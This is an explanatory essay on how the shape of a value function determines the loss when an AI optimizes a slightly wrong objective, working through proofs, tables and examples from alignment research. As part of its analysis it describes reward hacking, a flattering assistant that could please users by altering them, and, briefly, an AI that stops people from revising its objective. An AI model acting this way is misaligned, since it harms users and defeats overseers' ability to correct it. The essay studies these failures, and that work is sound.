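# How the Shape of a Value Function Determines Tolerance to Small Errors in AI Objectives

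## What makes an AI objective nearly right, and how is lost value measured?

Engineers either write down an objective for an artificial intelligence (AI) system or, more often now, train the system until it behaves as though it had one. The objective should match what people care about, but it rarely does so exactly. AI safety researchers have disagreed for nearly two decades about how much the mismatch would matter in a very capable system. Some expect that a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any person) pursuing a slightly wrong objective would produce a future with almost nothing worth having. Others expect a nearly right objective to produce a nearly right future. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about the shape of value itself: whether twice the resources make a future twice as good, and whether plenty of one good thing can make up for the lack of another.

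An assistant that learned to be helpful from users' ratings might have a concept of helpfulness that gives slightly too much weight to how pleased a user feels at the end of a conversation, and slightly too little to how that user is doing a year later. In an ordinary chatbot, this error leads to some flattery and some bad advice. But if the same assistant ran most of an economy and could influence what people want, it could easily please users by changing them. How much of what people value would be left?

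The good record of weak AI systems is poor evidence about whether stronger ones are safe, because we would expect that record either way. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that AIs already run on misspecified objectives, because human preferences are too complex to write down, and that most known cases of reward hacking (scoring well on the objective by means the designers did not want) have been benign. It also proves that, under certain conditions, a fixed objective about outcomes leads to catastrophe once capabilities are advanced enough, while simple or random behavior stays safe under those same conditions.

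### Two functions and a scale

The true value function, V, gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is by the standard used to judge the AI, such as a moral theory or the considered values of some group of people. The AI objective, U, often called a proxy, is the function the AI actually optimizes. A near-miss is a U that differs only slightly from V by some stated measure. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) model training as a process in which researchers cannot make U equal to V but can require U to pass a similarity test before they deploy the AI. An objective is then nearly right if it passes the test, and one can ask how bad a passing objective might be.

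Treating an AI's objective as a single value function is an idealization. A real assistant may be closer to a bundle of habits, some of them prohibitions, such as "do not lie", that don't rank outcomes. A single function best fits a consistent agent that cares about results, which is also the agent that pessimists worry about most.

A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much value an error loses, so V needs a scale, and the usual way to get one is to compare gambles. *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series from the research organization Forethought, does this by giving extinction the value 0 and the best feasible future the value 1. The value of any other future F, V(F), is the probability p at which a guarantee of F is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a 50% chance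 of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction.

The two end points are extinction and the best feasible future. Extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as estimated by a much better informed observer, rather than the physical limit of goodness. Using that observer's estimate keeps the benchmark from moving whenever someone's expectations improve.

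The scale can give uncomfortable results. One of Forethought's test cases is a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live free, happy and abundant lives, on Earth or beyond it as they choose. Most people's first reaction is to value this future close to 1. But anyone who values it below 0.6 has to accept that a 60 percent chance of the best feasible future, with a 40 percent chance of extinction, is a better prospect. Forethought adds that the better prospect isn't necessarily the right one to choose, since one may think it wrong to take such risks on other people's behalf.

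The method works only for moral views that consistently compare every pair of prospects. The formal requirements, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made standard in decision theory, are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence (mixing the same third possibility into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it). Some reasonable views do not meet these requirements, for instance because they hold that two very different futures are incomparable. On such views, there may be no number for how much value was lost.

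Where the requirements hold, they fix V except for its zero point and its unit. Raw values therefore mean little by themselves, but ratios of differences mean a great deal, and the share of value lost is such a ratio:

L = [V(best) − V(F)] / [V(best) − V(extinction)]

Replacing V with aV + b, where a is positive, leaves L unchanged because b drops out of each difference and a cancels. On Forethought's scale, where extinction is 0 and the best achievable future is 1, the formula reduces to L = 1 − V(F), so a future worse than extinction gives L greater than 1. In one of the models that Cross and colleagues use, zero instead marks the worst imaginable outcome. If extinction sat at 0.2 on such a scale and the best achievable outcome at 1, an outcome at 0.6 would give L = 0.4/0.8, a loss of half.

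The same freedom of scale makes "slightly" hard to define. Multiplying an AI's objective by a thousand leaves its behavior unchanged but greatly changes the numerical gap between U and V. Any claim that the two functions differ by at most some amount therefore assumes a common scale, and whoever makes the claim has to justify that scale.

### Resources, fulfillment and combination

People who call value "linear" or "concave" may have any of three different curves in mind.

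One curve relates the matter and energy available to a future to how good that future can be if they are used as well as possible. Value is linear in resources if twice as much gives twice the value, concave if each further unit adds less than the one before, and bounded if it cannot pass a fixed ceiling. Forethought notes that a galaxy filled with flourishing lives could be worth billions of times as much as a future that never left our solar system. On such a linear view, a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the galaxy, with extinction otherwise, could be better than a guaranteed utopia in our solar system. A bounded view whose ceiling lies near what one solar system can supply gives that utopia a value close to 1. The value scale is derived from gambles, so being concave in resources is the same property as being unwilling to stake a good small future on a vast one.

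A different curve shows how value changes as one component of it is more fully realized while resources stay fixed. As a society goes from no variety to a great deal of it, value might rise steadily, rise fast and level off, or stay near zero up to some threshold. For someone who thinks a modest amount of variety is plenty, the curve levels off early. That person can still think that two such societies are exactly twice as good as one.

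Lost value also depends on how the components of value combine. Suppose a future scores 1 for happiness, 1 for freedom and 0 for variety, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its value is two thirds if the components are substitutes and value is their average, but zero if they are complements and value is their product.

A value function can tolerate diverted resources without tolerating a missing component of value, or the reverse. Suppose value is r(R) × (happiness × freedom × variety), where r(R) is a function of resources R that soon reaches a ceiling. An AI that diverts half of the universe's resources to some worthless purpose then loses almost no value, but one that leaves out variety loses all of it. Suppose instead that value is R times the average of the three scores, so that more of one can make up for less of another. If the scores would otherwise be equal, leaving out variety loses a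 third of the value, while diverting half of the resources loses half.

### The claim that value is fragile

The pessimistic position takes its name from *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky claimed that a future not shaped by goals inherited in reliable detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth." The essay answers an imagined cosmopolitan who would happily leave the galaxy to strange minds with strange pleasures. Yudkowsky would welcome such a galaxy too, but he thinks it would be a success that depends on that inheritance. Without it, he thinks the likely result is dull and pointless, like a universe full of paperclips.

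Yudkowsky gives three examples of minds that get almost everything right:

- A mind has nearly the whole of human value but lacks boredom. It finds one highly optimized experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind knows which feelings people most enjoy but not that the feelings should be about something real. It feels as though it has made a discovery, found a lover or helped a friend, and does none of these things.
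- A mind values everything humans value except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, and nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits to not knowing whether this last case is possible.

Yudkowsky argues that a very intelligent mind need not see endless repetition as worthless, because the human wish for novelty comes from evolution and intelligence doesn't require it. Most possible maximizers would explore only enough to find a good option, then exploit it over and over.

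Yudkowsky's essay makes two claims. The first, that a future full of paperclips has no value, is easy to accept, but a paperclip maximizer is not a near-miss. The second, which does concern near-misses, is that losing a single dimension of value can make the whole worthless. Yudkowsky is more careful here than the title suggests, claiming this of some single losses but not all. The essay relies on years of earlier posts for its defense, so it works better as a thesis with illustrations than as a proof. Each illustration removes a whole dimension of value, which Katja Grace has objected is a rather special way of being slightly wrong. Her *But exactly how complex and fragile* recounts the traditional argument, and she also doubts that it applies to concepts a system learns from examples.

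In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, drew a broader lesson from Yudkowsky's work, that optimizing a slightly wrong utility function to the extreme tends to end in "valueless/horrible places." Yudkowsky's own writing gives this broader version some support. Carlsmith cites a passage in which Yudkowsky imagines an exact thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and expects the value an AI creates to fall rapidly as the bytes mutate. That covers small changes in many directions, not only deletions. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, and he notes that if it holds for any two slightly different value functions, it applies between people as well as between people and machines.

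Fragility concerns two settled value functions and what happens when someone optimizes hard for one of them. Whether two minds with slightly different starting dispositions would settle on the same function, given time to think, is a separate question. If a wide range of starting points leads to the same function, small differences in character would be harmless even if value were extremely fragile. If reflection leads similar minds to different functions, those functions might still be tolerant enough that each mind would be content in the other's ideal future. A small difference in character makes one mind's ideal future worthless to another only if value is fragile and reflection also leads similar minds to different functions. Carlsmith regards the hope that humans would robustly converge as a strong empirical hypothesis that still lacks a defense. For the assistant with the skewed idea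 of helpfulness, the objective that matters is the one it pursues after any such reflection, which may not be the one its developers tested.

The word "extreme" also matters. Even mild optimization for paperclips produces little that people want, because making paperclips has almost nothing in common with human goals. Slightly different concepts of helpfulness lead to the same action in most ordinary situations, and it takes a wide search through unusual options to find actions on which they differ.

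### Fragile to which errors, under what process?

Value is fragile to some small changes in a value function but not to others. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, gives an example of each. Putting a minus sign in front of the function is about the smallest edit one can make, yet optimizing the result gives the worst possible outcome. But if the values resemble a convex loss function (a smooth bowl with one lowest point), a small change in the parameters moves the optimum only a little.

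Fragility measures how much the goodness of the final outcome changes when the goals of whatever is steering events are disturbed. It is undefined until we specify the disturbance and the process that turns goals into outcomes. For example, a maximizer and a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top few percent of its options, can produce very different results from the same flawed objective. Two people can therefore agree about how an AI's goals are wrong and still disagree about whether value is fragile, because one imagines a single system seizing control overnight and the other imagines a gradual spread of AI services that people keep correcting.

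One reason to leave the process out is that an answer about fragility is most useful if it can be reused in many scenarios. The question would then be only which measures of distance between U and V guarantee a good outcome when the distance is small, and the choice of measure would depend on the scenario. If one AI takes over quickly, the relevant notion of "similar" probably comes from how that AI represents the world. If thousands of AI-run companies shape the future, outcomes with similar profits may count as similar. The scenario also determines which states of the world are reachable, and the mathematical problem becomes whether the reachable state that maximizes U comes close to maximizing V.

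As a toy calculation, suppose the state that U favors lies a small displacement d from the state that is best by V. Near a smooth peak, the loss is roughly ½ Σ kᵢdᵢ², where kᵢ measures how sharply V curves downward in direction i. A displacement of 0.1 in a direction with k = 2 loses 0.01. The same displacement with k = 200 loses 1, the whole difference in value between the best future and extinction. The loss therefore depends on how sensitive V is in the direction of the error. The approximation holds only close to the peak, and pessimists fear that the optimum of U lies nowhere near it. The distance approach also still depends partly on the process, because a quantilizer and a maximizer with the same objective and the same reachable states end up in different places.

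Four measures of "small" cover most of the literature on near-misses.

The strictest definition requires the error to be small everywhere: |U(x) − V(x)| ≤ ε for every outcome x, or for every policy the AI could follow. Accuracy on tested examples does not guarantee this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the two because optimization can lead a system to policies where the error is much larger than in any test.

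An error can instead be small on average, or in most cases. Cross and colleagues consider tests that limit either the share of states on which the two functions disagree or the probability that they disagree by more than a set tolerance on a randomly sampled state. In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches, which allow four settings. It rates three of them as people do but gives the highest rating to the fourth, which makes two trains collide, so the functions disagree on a quarter of the states. With twenty switches there would be more than a million settings, and a single fatal mistake would be a disagreement on less than one in a million of them.

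The AI's objective may also contain all the right components with the wrong weights. If true value is 2a + b, the AI might maximize a + 2b. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but trades them off at a rate the owners would reject. The flattering assistant is another example, since it gives some weight to how its users fare in the long run.

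Last, a component may be missing, as in Yudkowsky's examples. *On the fragility of values*, a forum post, uses a toy model where true value is the minimum of a hundred components, including friendship, love and autonomy, and the programmers forget autonomy. The error is only one part in a hundred when measured by the length of the definition, but it is huge when measured by the gap between the two functions. The AI has no reason to raise autonomy above zero in the world its objective ranks highest, so the true value of that world is probably zero too.

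## When does a small error cost only a little?

If an AI objective is close to true value at every outcome the AI could bring about, optimizing it cannot do much harm, however powerful the AI is. Suppose the true value function V and the AI objective U differ by at most ε at every reachable outcome. Let B be the reachable outcome with the highest V, and let C be the outcome the AI chooses because it has the highest U. Then V(C) ≥ U(C) − ε, U(C) ≥ U(B), and U(B) ≥ V(B) − ε, so the true value of C is at most 2ε below that of B.

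- V(C) ≥ U(C) − ε, because U overrates C by at most ε.
- U(C) ≥ U(B), because the AI chose C when it could have had B.
- U(B) ≥ V(B) − ε, because U underrates B by at most ε.

Together these give V(C) ≥ V(B) − 2ε, so the AI's choice falls short of the best by at most twice the error. If extinction has value 0 and the best outcome has value 1, an error of 0.01 loses at most 2 percent of the best outcome's value. An AI that stops searching early, at an outcome whose U is within δ of the highest, loses at most 2ε + δ.

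Without further assumptions, the limit cannot be tighter. If B is worth 1 and C is worth 0.98, and U rates both at 0.99, the AI has no reason to prefer B and may choose C, losing the full 0.02. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of V, so it applies equally to a simple value function and to one with a thousand exacting requirements, and the only difficulty is satisfying its premise.

The proof involves only two outcomes, the one the AI chooses (C) and the one it ought to choose. U must not overrate the first or underrate the second, and its errors about other outcomes do no harm. But nobody knows in advance which outcome C will be, because that depends partly on U's errors. The more U overrates an outcome, the more likely the AI is to choose it. The premise therefore has to cover every reachable outcome. Measured across all of them, the flipped minus sign in *Formalizing the fragility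 of values* is a huge error.

Statisticians use the same argument to show that machine learning can work. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) consider a learner that picks whichever prediction rule makes the fewest errors on a sample. If every rule's error rate on the sample is within ε/2 of its true error rate, the chosen rule's true error rate is within ε of the best rule's. The sample needed to get every rule that close grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. By their formula, about 96,000 examples are enough to measure the error rates of a million rules to within 0.01, with 99 percent confidence. A million times as many rules would need about 165,000 examples.

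This result doesn't automatically apply to AI objectives. The formula assumes that each measured score is an unbiased sample of the true score, so that random errors average out with more data. If the people who rate an assistant prefer flattery, collecting more ratings measures that preference more precisely but doesn't reduce the error it causes.

### When the error is small only on average

The word "reachable" in the premise matters as much as "every". *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that can reach three states, which its user ranks A, then B, then C. The agent has learned the ranking A, C, B. While A is available, the agent goes there, as the user wants, and no test of its behavior will reveal the error. If A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's least favorite. A new technology or a change in the AI's own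 abilities can also alter which outcomes are reachable, and an objective that was close enough on the old set may not be close enough on the new one.

Gleave and colleagues wanted to measure the distance between two reward functions (functions that score each step an AI takes) without having to train an AI on either. One of their results replaces the largest error with an average. It says that the loss from optimizing the wrong reward function is at most

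2K/(1 − γ) × (average gap between the two functions).

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and dividing by 1 − γ turns an error per step into an error over a whole run. The coverage factor K is how many times more often an optimized AI might take a given step than that step appears in the sample used to compute the average error. With a single step and K equal to 1, the formula reduces to the 2ε guarantee, with the average error in place of the largest.

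K is rarely close to 1, because an optimized AI concentrates on a few of the many possible steps. If the sample covers all possible steps evenly, K can be as large as the number of possible steps. An environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10 million of them, counting each combination of starting state, action and next state. With K that large, an average error of one millionth allows a loss of 20, even before accounting for later steps. Since one step is worth at most 1, the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss.

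The bound is more useful when the sample resembles what the optimized AI will do. Gleave and colleagues advise covering the plausible steps broadly and leaving out the impossible ones, which lowers K. In their experiments, a related distance predicted the performance of trained agents. Researchers building an AI much more capable than themselves would most like to apply this advice, but they are also the least able to say which steps are plausible.

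When outcomes vary continuously, even the factor K is not enough. An optimized AI may use only a thin set of outcomes that contributes nothing to the average error, so the two functions can differ there by any amount. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the functions are smooth, meaning that reward cannot change faster than some fixed rate between neighboring steps. A large error at one point must then be surrounded by fairly large errors, which raise the average. Under this assumption, and with a sample that covers everything, the loss shrinks to zero as the average error does.

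Smoothness gives less protection when the world can vary in more ways. Suppose an outcome consists of variables that each run from 0 to 1, and that the error changes between two outcomes by no more than the largest change in any single variable. If the average error is one millionth, then with one variable the error cannot exceed about 0.0014 anywhere. With a hundred variables, it can reach 0.91 at some outcome, because a region that spans most of each variable's range can still take up almost none of the total volume.

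Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because data alone cannot show how good unsampled outcomes are. The no-free-lunch theorem, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove for yes-or-no questions, makes this precise. For any learning method that sees fewer than half of the possible inputs, there is a task on which it has at least a one-in-seven chance of getting an eighth or more of the answers wrong, although another method would get them all right. Cross and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result about continuous value functions. If an AI objective is allowed to differ from true value by more than a set tolerance, no matter how rarely, then some allowed objective ranks the worst outcome highest. They add that their example is not natural and that they have not shown such objectives to be likely.

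Whether a loss is small also depends on how it is measured. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* gives an upper bound on the loss in units of reward, but *STARC* (2023) argues that the loss relative to the total reward available is more informative. A loss of 0.01 is trivial if the reachable outcomes run from 0 to 1, but it is the whole range if they run from 0.50 to 0.51. Measuring the share of value lost makes a similar correction.

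An objective can also be far from the correct one and cause no loss. If an environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, every objective leads to the same result. Gleave and colleagues use this case to show that no measure of distance between reward functions can guarantee a loss above zero in every environment.

### Diminishing returns

The 2ε guarantee describes the worst case, and the loss is often far smaller when the value function is concave. Suppose one unit of resources is divided between two components of value, with x going to one and y = 1 − x to the other, and true value is x^0.5 × y^0.5. Each component has diminishing returns, and the best division is half and half, which gives a value of 0.5. Now suppose an AI has the wrong weights and maximizes x^a × y^(1 − a) instead. The logarithm of this objective has slope a/x − (1 − a)/(1 − x), which is zero at x = a, so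 the AI gives each component a share of resources equal to its weight.

| Weights in the AI objective | Share of value lost | Estimate from the square rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 8.3% | 8% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 40% | 32% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 80% | 48% |
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 50% |

An AI that gives two equally important components weights of 0.6 and 0.4 has their ratio wrong by 50 percent, but it still achieves 98 percent of the possible value. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it loses 40 percent. If it gives one component no weight, it loses all the value, because true value here is a product.

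The last column uses the square rule, under which the loss near a smooth peak grows with the square of the error. The top of a smooth hill is level, so a short step sideways loses almost no height. Here the rule gives a loss of twice the square of the error in the weight, so doubling the error from 0.05 to 0.1 quadruples the loss from 0.5 to 2 percent. The rule becomes less accurate as the error grows, and in this example it underestimates the loss. With all the weight on one component, it predicts a loss of 50 percent when the true loss is 100 percent.

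In general, suppose the AI's objective is V plus an error whose slope at the best outcome is s, and let k be the curvature of V there, meaning how sharply V bends downward. The AI settles about s/k from the peak, where the slopes of V and the error cancel. The loss there is about ½k(s/k)², or s²/(2k). In the example, k is 2 and an error of 0.1 in the weight gives a slope of 0.2, so the displacement is 0.1 and the loss is 0.01, which is 2 percent of the best achievable value of 0.5.

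Sharper curvature can therefore increase or decrease the loss, depending on the kind of error. If something pushes the outcome a fixed distance from the peak, sharper curvature makes the loss larger. If the error in the AI's objective has a fixed slope, sharper curvature makes the loss smaller, because the AI's optimum moves less. Raising k from 2 to 200 in the example would shrink the displacement from 0.1 to 0.001 and the loss from 0.01 to 0.0001. People who care intensely about getting a balance right are not necessarily worse off with an imperfect AI, provided that the AI's objective has the same sharp peak.

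The square rule also depends on information that the 2ε guarantee leaves out. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the AI objective and true value differ most, by about 0.075, when about 93 percent of the resources go to the favored component. The guarantee therefore allows a loss of 0.15, or 30 percent of the best value, but the actual loss is 2 percent.

The rule holds only if the error is small and changes gradually. An error that is tiny everywhere but rises and falls steeply can move the AI's optimum far, and then only the 2ε guarantee remains. True value must also be smooth at its peak. Suppose value is the smaller of x and y, as when people need two things in equal amounts and a surplus of either is useless. An AI that chooses 0.6 and 0.4 gets 0.4 out of a possible 0.5, a loss of 20 percent, ten times as much as before. This function is also concave, but it has a sharp corner at its peak,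 so the loss grows in proportion to the error.

Economists have long relied on the fact that a smooth value function is nearly flat around its peak. The envelope theorem implies that when conditions shift slightly, someone who sticks to the old best choice does almost as well as someone who works out the new one. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen built on this in 1985 with the idea of near-rational behavior, which departs from the optimum but causes the person only a "second order" loss, meaning one that grows with the square of the disturbance and is negligible when the disturbance is small.

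A mistake that barely harms the person who makes it can still have large effects on everything else, which is much of why economists were interested in such mistakes. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* starts with a fully classical economy, where a rise in demand changes prices but not output. If some firms respond by hiring and producing more, their behavior is near-rational, yet fluctuations in demand can now move the output of the whole economy. The same caution applies to an AI objective. Moving from an even split of resources to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers total value by 2 percent when the value function depends on both components, but someone who values only the component with the smaller share, in proportion to its resources, is 20 percent worse off.

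The AI's objective needs diminishing returns as well. Suppose true value is still x^0.5 × y^0.5, but the AI treats the components as interchangeable and maximizes 0.51x + 0.49y. It puts everything into x, which reduces true value to zero. The 2ε guarantee does not help, because the two functions differ by 0.51 at that outcome. Concave true value makes an even balance best, but the AI's objective must also be concave to keep the AI near that balance.

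### Linear value

The estimate s²/(2k) grows without limit as the curvature k goes to zero, which suggests that linear value behaves differently. When value is linear, there is no interior peak for the AI to settle near. Each unit of resources adds the same value as the last, so the best plan is to put everything into the use that yields the most per unit. The AI therefore puts everything into the use its objective rates highest.

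Suppose true value is 0.52x + 0.48y. The best plan puts everything into x and is worth 0.52. An AI with the two weights reversed puts everything into y, which is worth 0.48. It loses only 7.7 percent of the value (0.04/0.52), even though every unit of resources went to the wrong place. In the concave example, sending a tenth of the resources to the wrong place lost 2 percent of the value. Linearity alone does not make a small error disastrous, and the 2ε guarantee applies to linear value functions as it does to any other shape. The reversed weights are never off by more than 0.04 at any division of the resources, so the loss could not have exceeded 0.08.

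With concave value, the loss rises smoothly from zero as the error grows, whereas with linear value it stays at zero until the AI's ranking of the uses flips, and then it jumps. In the linear case, as long as the AI's two weights add up to 1, any weight on x above one half gives a perfect result, whether it is 0.51 or 0.99, and any weight below one half causes the same 7.7 percent loss. Some large errors, such as valuing the best use far too highly, therefore cause a loss with concave value but none with linear value.

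The jump can also be very large. If y is worth a thousandth as much per unit as x, an AI that prefers y loses 99.9 percent of the value. By the 2ε guarantee, this can happen only if the objective is off by at least 0.4995 at some reachable outcome, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. Such an objective is not a near-miss by the strictest definition, but it can easily look like one. Suppose true value is x + 0.001y and the AI's objective is x + 1.001y. The two differ by y, so they differ by at most 0.01 in a world where y never takes more than 1 percent of the resources. Developers who tested the objective only in such a world would find it very accurate. Once the AI controls how the resources are divided, it puts them all into y.

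Diminishing returns reduce the loss from the same mistake. If the weights stay the same but each use is worth the square root of the resources it gets, true value is √x + 0.001√y and the AI maximizes √x + 1.001√y. The AI now splits the resources almost evenly, because neglecting x would lower its own objective too. It loses 29 percent of the achievable value instead of 99.9 percent, which is still a serious loss.

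When value is linear, the share of value lost is 1 minus the ratio of the chosen use's true value per unit of resources to that of the best use, however many uses there are. Once the AI has picked a use, its beliefs about the others don't affect the loss, even if they are correct, because those uses receive nothing. Whether the loss is closer to 7.7 percent or 99.9 percent depends on the true value of the chosen use, and so on how widely the possible uses of resources differ in value.

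## What happens when a component of value is missing or misweighted?

An AI objective can be right about most components of value but omit one entirely. Such omissions are easy to make because some components are much harder to measure than others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives two everyday examples: a checker that runs the visible tests on a program but ignores how many resources the program uses, and a scorer that rewards long answers without properly checking that they are correct. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modeled this kind of mistake mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, and later theoretical work has started from their model.

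### Components that share a budget

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each component of value (the paper calls them attributes). True value and cost both rise with every component. Only states within a fixed cost limit are possible, so at the limit, more of one component means less of another. Each component also has a minimum. The designers write an objective that includes only some of the components. The AI then changes the world step by step, by any route, until that objective is as high as possible.

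Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four scores. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. As the system optimizes this objective, true value rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly.

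True value is highest, at 20, when each of the four components scores 5. If the objective includes only two components and weights them equally, the AI ends with about 7.1 on each of them and 0 on the other two, for a total of 14.1. A platform that started with 1 for revenue, 5 for engagement quality and 6 for each of the other two had a total of 18, so it would have done better to switch the AI off. In the paper's simulations, true value ends below its starting point whichever two components the designers include in the objective.

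The paper's first theorem is that if the AI settles on a final state, every unnamed component is at its floor there. If an unnamed component were still above its floor, the AI could lower it slightly without changing the objective, then raise the objective by spending the freed resources on a named component, so the state would not be final. The argument doesn't depend on how the AI searches. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* similarly argues that in real systems a flawed scorer causes trouble whether developers use it to adjust a model's weights, to pick the best of many outputs or to rewrite a prompt.

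Driving a component of value to its minimum can be harmless. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosophical study of the same model, gives an example. Suppose x and y can add up to at most 5, true value is x + 2y, and the AI maximizes y alone. The plan with the highest true value also makes x as small as possible, so the AI chooses that plan even though its objective omits x.

### When the loss has no limit

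Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which omitting a component of value can cause an arbitrarily large loss. For every level of value, the set of feasible states that reach it, ignoring the floors on components, must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, this means that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. If the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes true value below any given level, as long as the floor of an omitted component is low enough. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete objective for which this result does not hold.

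Diminishing returns can be enough to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a component as the true value gained per unit of resources spent on it. They prove that the condition holds if three things are true:

- Each component's sensitivity never rises as the component grows, and it eventually shrinks to zero.
- True value and cost are both sums with a separate term for each component.
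- The cost of an extra unit of any component never drops below some positive amount.

Suppose true value is 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y), with x + y at most 10. The best state has 5 of each and is worth 1.99. An AI that maximizes x alone reduces y to its minimum and uses everything this frees to increase x.

| Floor of y | Final x | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 12 | −5.4 |
| −5 | 15 | −146 |
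| −10 | 20 | −22,024 |

If y is well-being, a score below zero would mean misery. With a floor of zero on y, the AI loses half of the value. With a floor of −10, it gives up 10 more units of well-being for 10 more units of x, which by then add almost no value. The result has a negative value thousands of times larger in magnitude than the value of the best state.

When the AI's objective included both components and had the same curved shape as true value, diminishing returns kept the AI near the right balance, because neglecting a component lowered the AI's own objective. An AI whose objective omits a component isn't penalized for neglecting it, and diminishing returns then mean that each step away from the balance reduces true value more than the last.

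### Freezing, correcting, or both

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and a combination of them. The simplest is to require the AI to keep every component of value that its objective omits at its current level. Any gain in the objective is then an equal gain in true value. But it is hard to hold a large and partly unknown set of things constant, and doing so isn't always desirable. If the objective omitted children's knowledge, the AI would have to stop children from learning.

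People can also revise the objective at regular intervals or switch the AI off. This doesn't help if the AI could do anything that raises its objective, because it could destroy a huge amount of a component the objective omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. The only safe policy is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the AI is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted components only as far as this helps the included ones. Then, including the components with the highest sensitivity guarantees that small steps improve the world.

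In the recommendation example, a component's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its score. With starting scores of 1, 5, 6 and 6, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.5, engagement quality 0.1 and the other two 0.083. The designers were therefore right to choose revenue and engagement quality at the start. That choice became wrong only when those two were no longer the scarcest, and the harm came from keeping the objective fixed after that point. Revising the objective works only if the AI changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and if it doesn't stop them from making the revision.

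The combination does best in theory. At each interval, people name only the most sensitive and the least sensitive component, and the AI holds all the others constant. If true value is concave and cost is convex, this process converges on the best possible state.

Neth doubts that designers could carry out this procedure. They would have to measure every component, and they would also have to measure true value to find the sensitivities. If they could measure true value, they would hardly need a substitute for it. Neth considers a more modest rule more plausible, in which designers optimize the best available objective and stop when things get worse. This requires people to know only whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard, because the effects may be delayed and a natural disaster or a hostile actor may change true value at the same time.

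### How much balance does the argument need?

Neth also finds the compactness condition too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the amount of harm still depends on the floors. Suppose true value is happiness plus beauty, and the two share resources so that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total value of 6.64. An AI that maximizes only happiness ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, a loss of 36 percent. People who started with 3 of each are worse off than before, but people who started with 2 of each are slightly better off, because the floor of zero kept the AI from trading away more beauty.

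The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every value function with a lower limit, yet a partial objective can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. When Neth puts the happiness example through an S-shaped curve that keeps value between 0 and 1, the condition fails, but the AI still reaches the same lopsided outcome.

Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some component missing from the objective is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that component at its minimum is worse than today's. An AI that fully optimizes the incomplete objective must then make the world worse. Neth's example is an academic department that maximizes its number of publications. The department may gain from publishing slightly less significant papers, but no number of papers makes up for significance falling to the minimum.

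Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, so it is easier to accept than a condition on exact amounts of value, but we can't tell from a ranking how much value the AI destroys. The condition nearly amounts to assuming that the neglected component is a complement to the rest, at least within what the available resources allow. The condition can easily fail if the components are substitutes.

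### Every component named, with the wrong trade-offs

The objectives in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model are what Neth calls subset proxies, which depend on some of the components and ignore the rest. Neth points out that a proxy can instead cover every component crudely. If true value is αx + βy and nobody knows the weights, designers may use x + y. They may also use something that only correlates with what they care about. The flattering assistant's objective covers every component crudely. An AI that learned its objective from a large amount of human writing and feedback might well resemble this assistant more than the recommender.

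Cross and colleagues analyze this case in their attributes framework, one of three in their paper. In this framework, training guarantees that the AI objective rises with every component that raises true value, so the two functions can differ only in how they trade components off against each other. The theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of possible states where no component can increase unless another decreases.

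An AI whose objective rises with every component of value always ends up on the frontier, because the objective would be higher at any possible state with more of one component and no less of the rest. The objective determines which point on the frontier the AI chooses. Cross and colleagues prove that for every point on the frontier, some objective of this kind is highest at exactly that point. The worst outcome that training might allow is therefore the worst point on the frontier.

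In the restaurant example, the agent has a fixed budget, so buying cheaper ingredients lets it serve more meals but leaves customers less satisfied. At one end of the frontier, it serves the most meals and customers get no satisfaction. The theorem implies that the agent may choose this end even if its objective gives weight to both meals and satisfaction.

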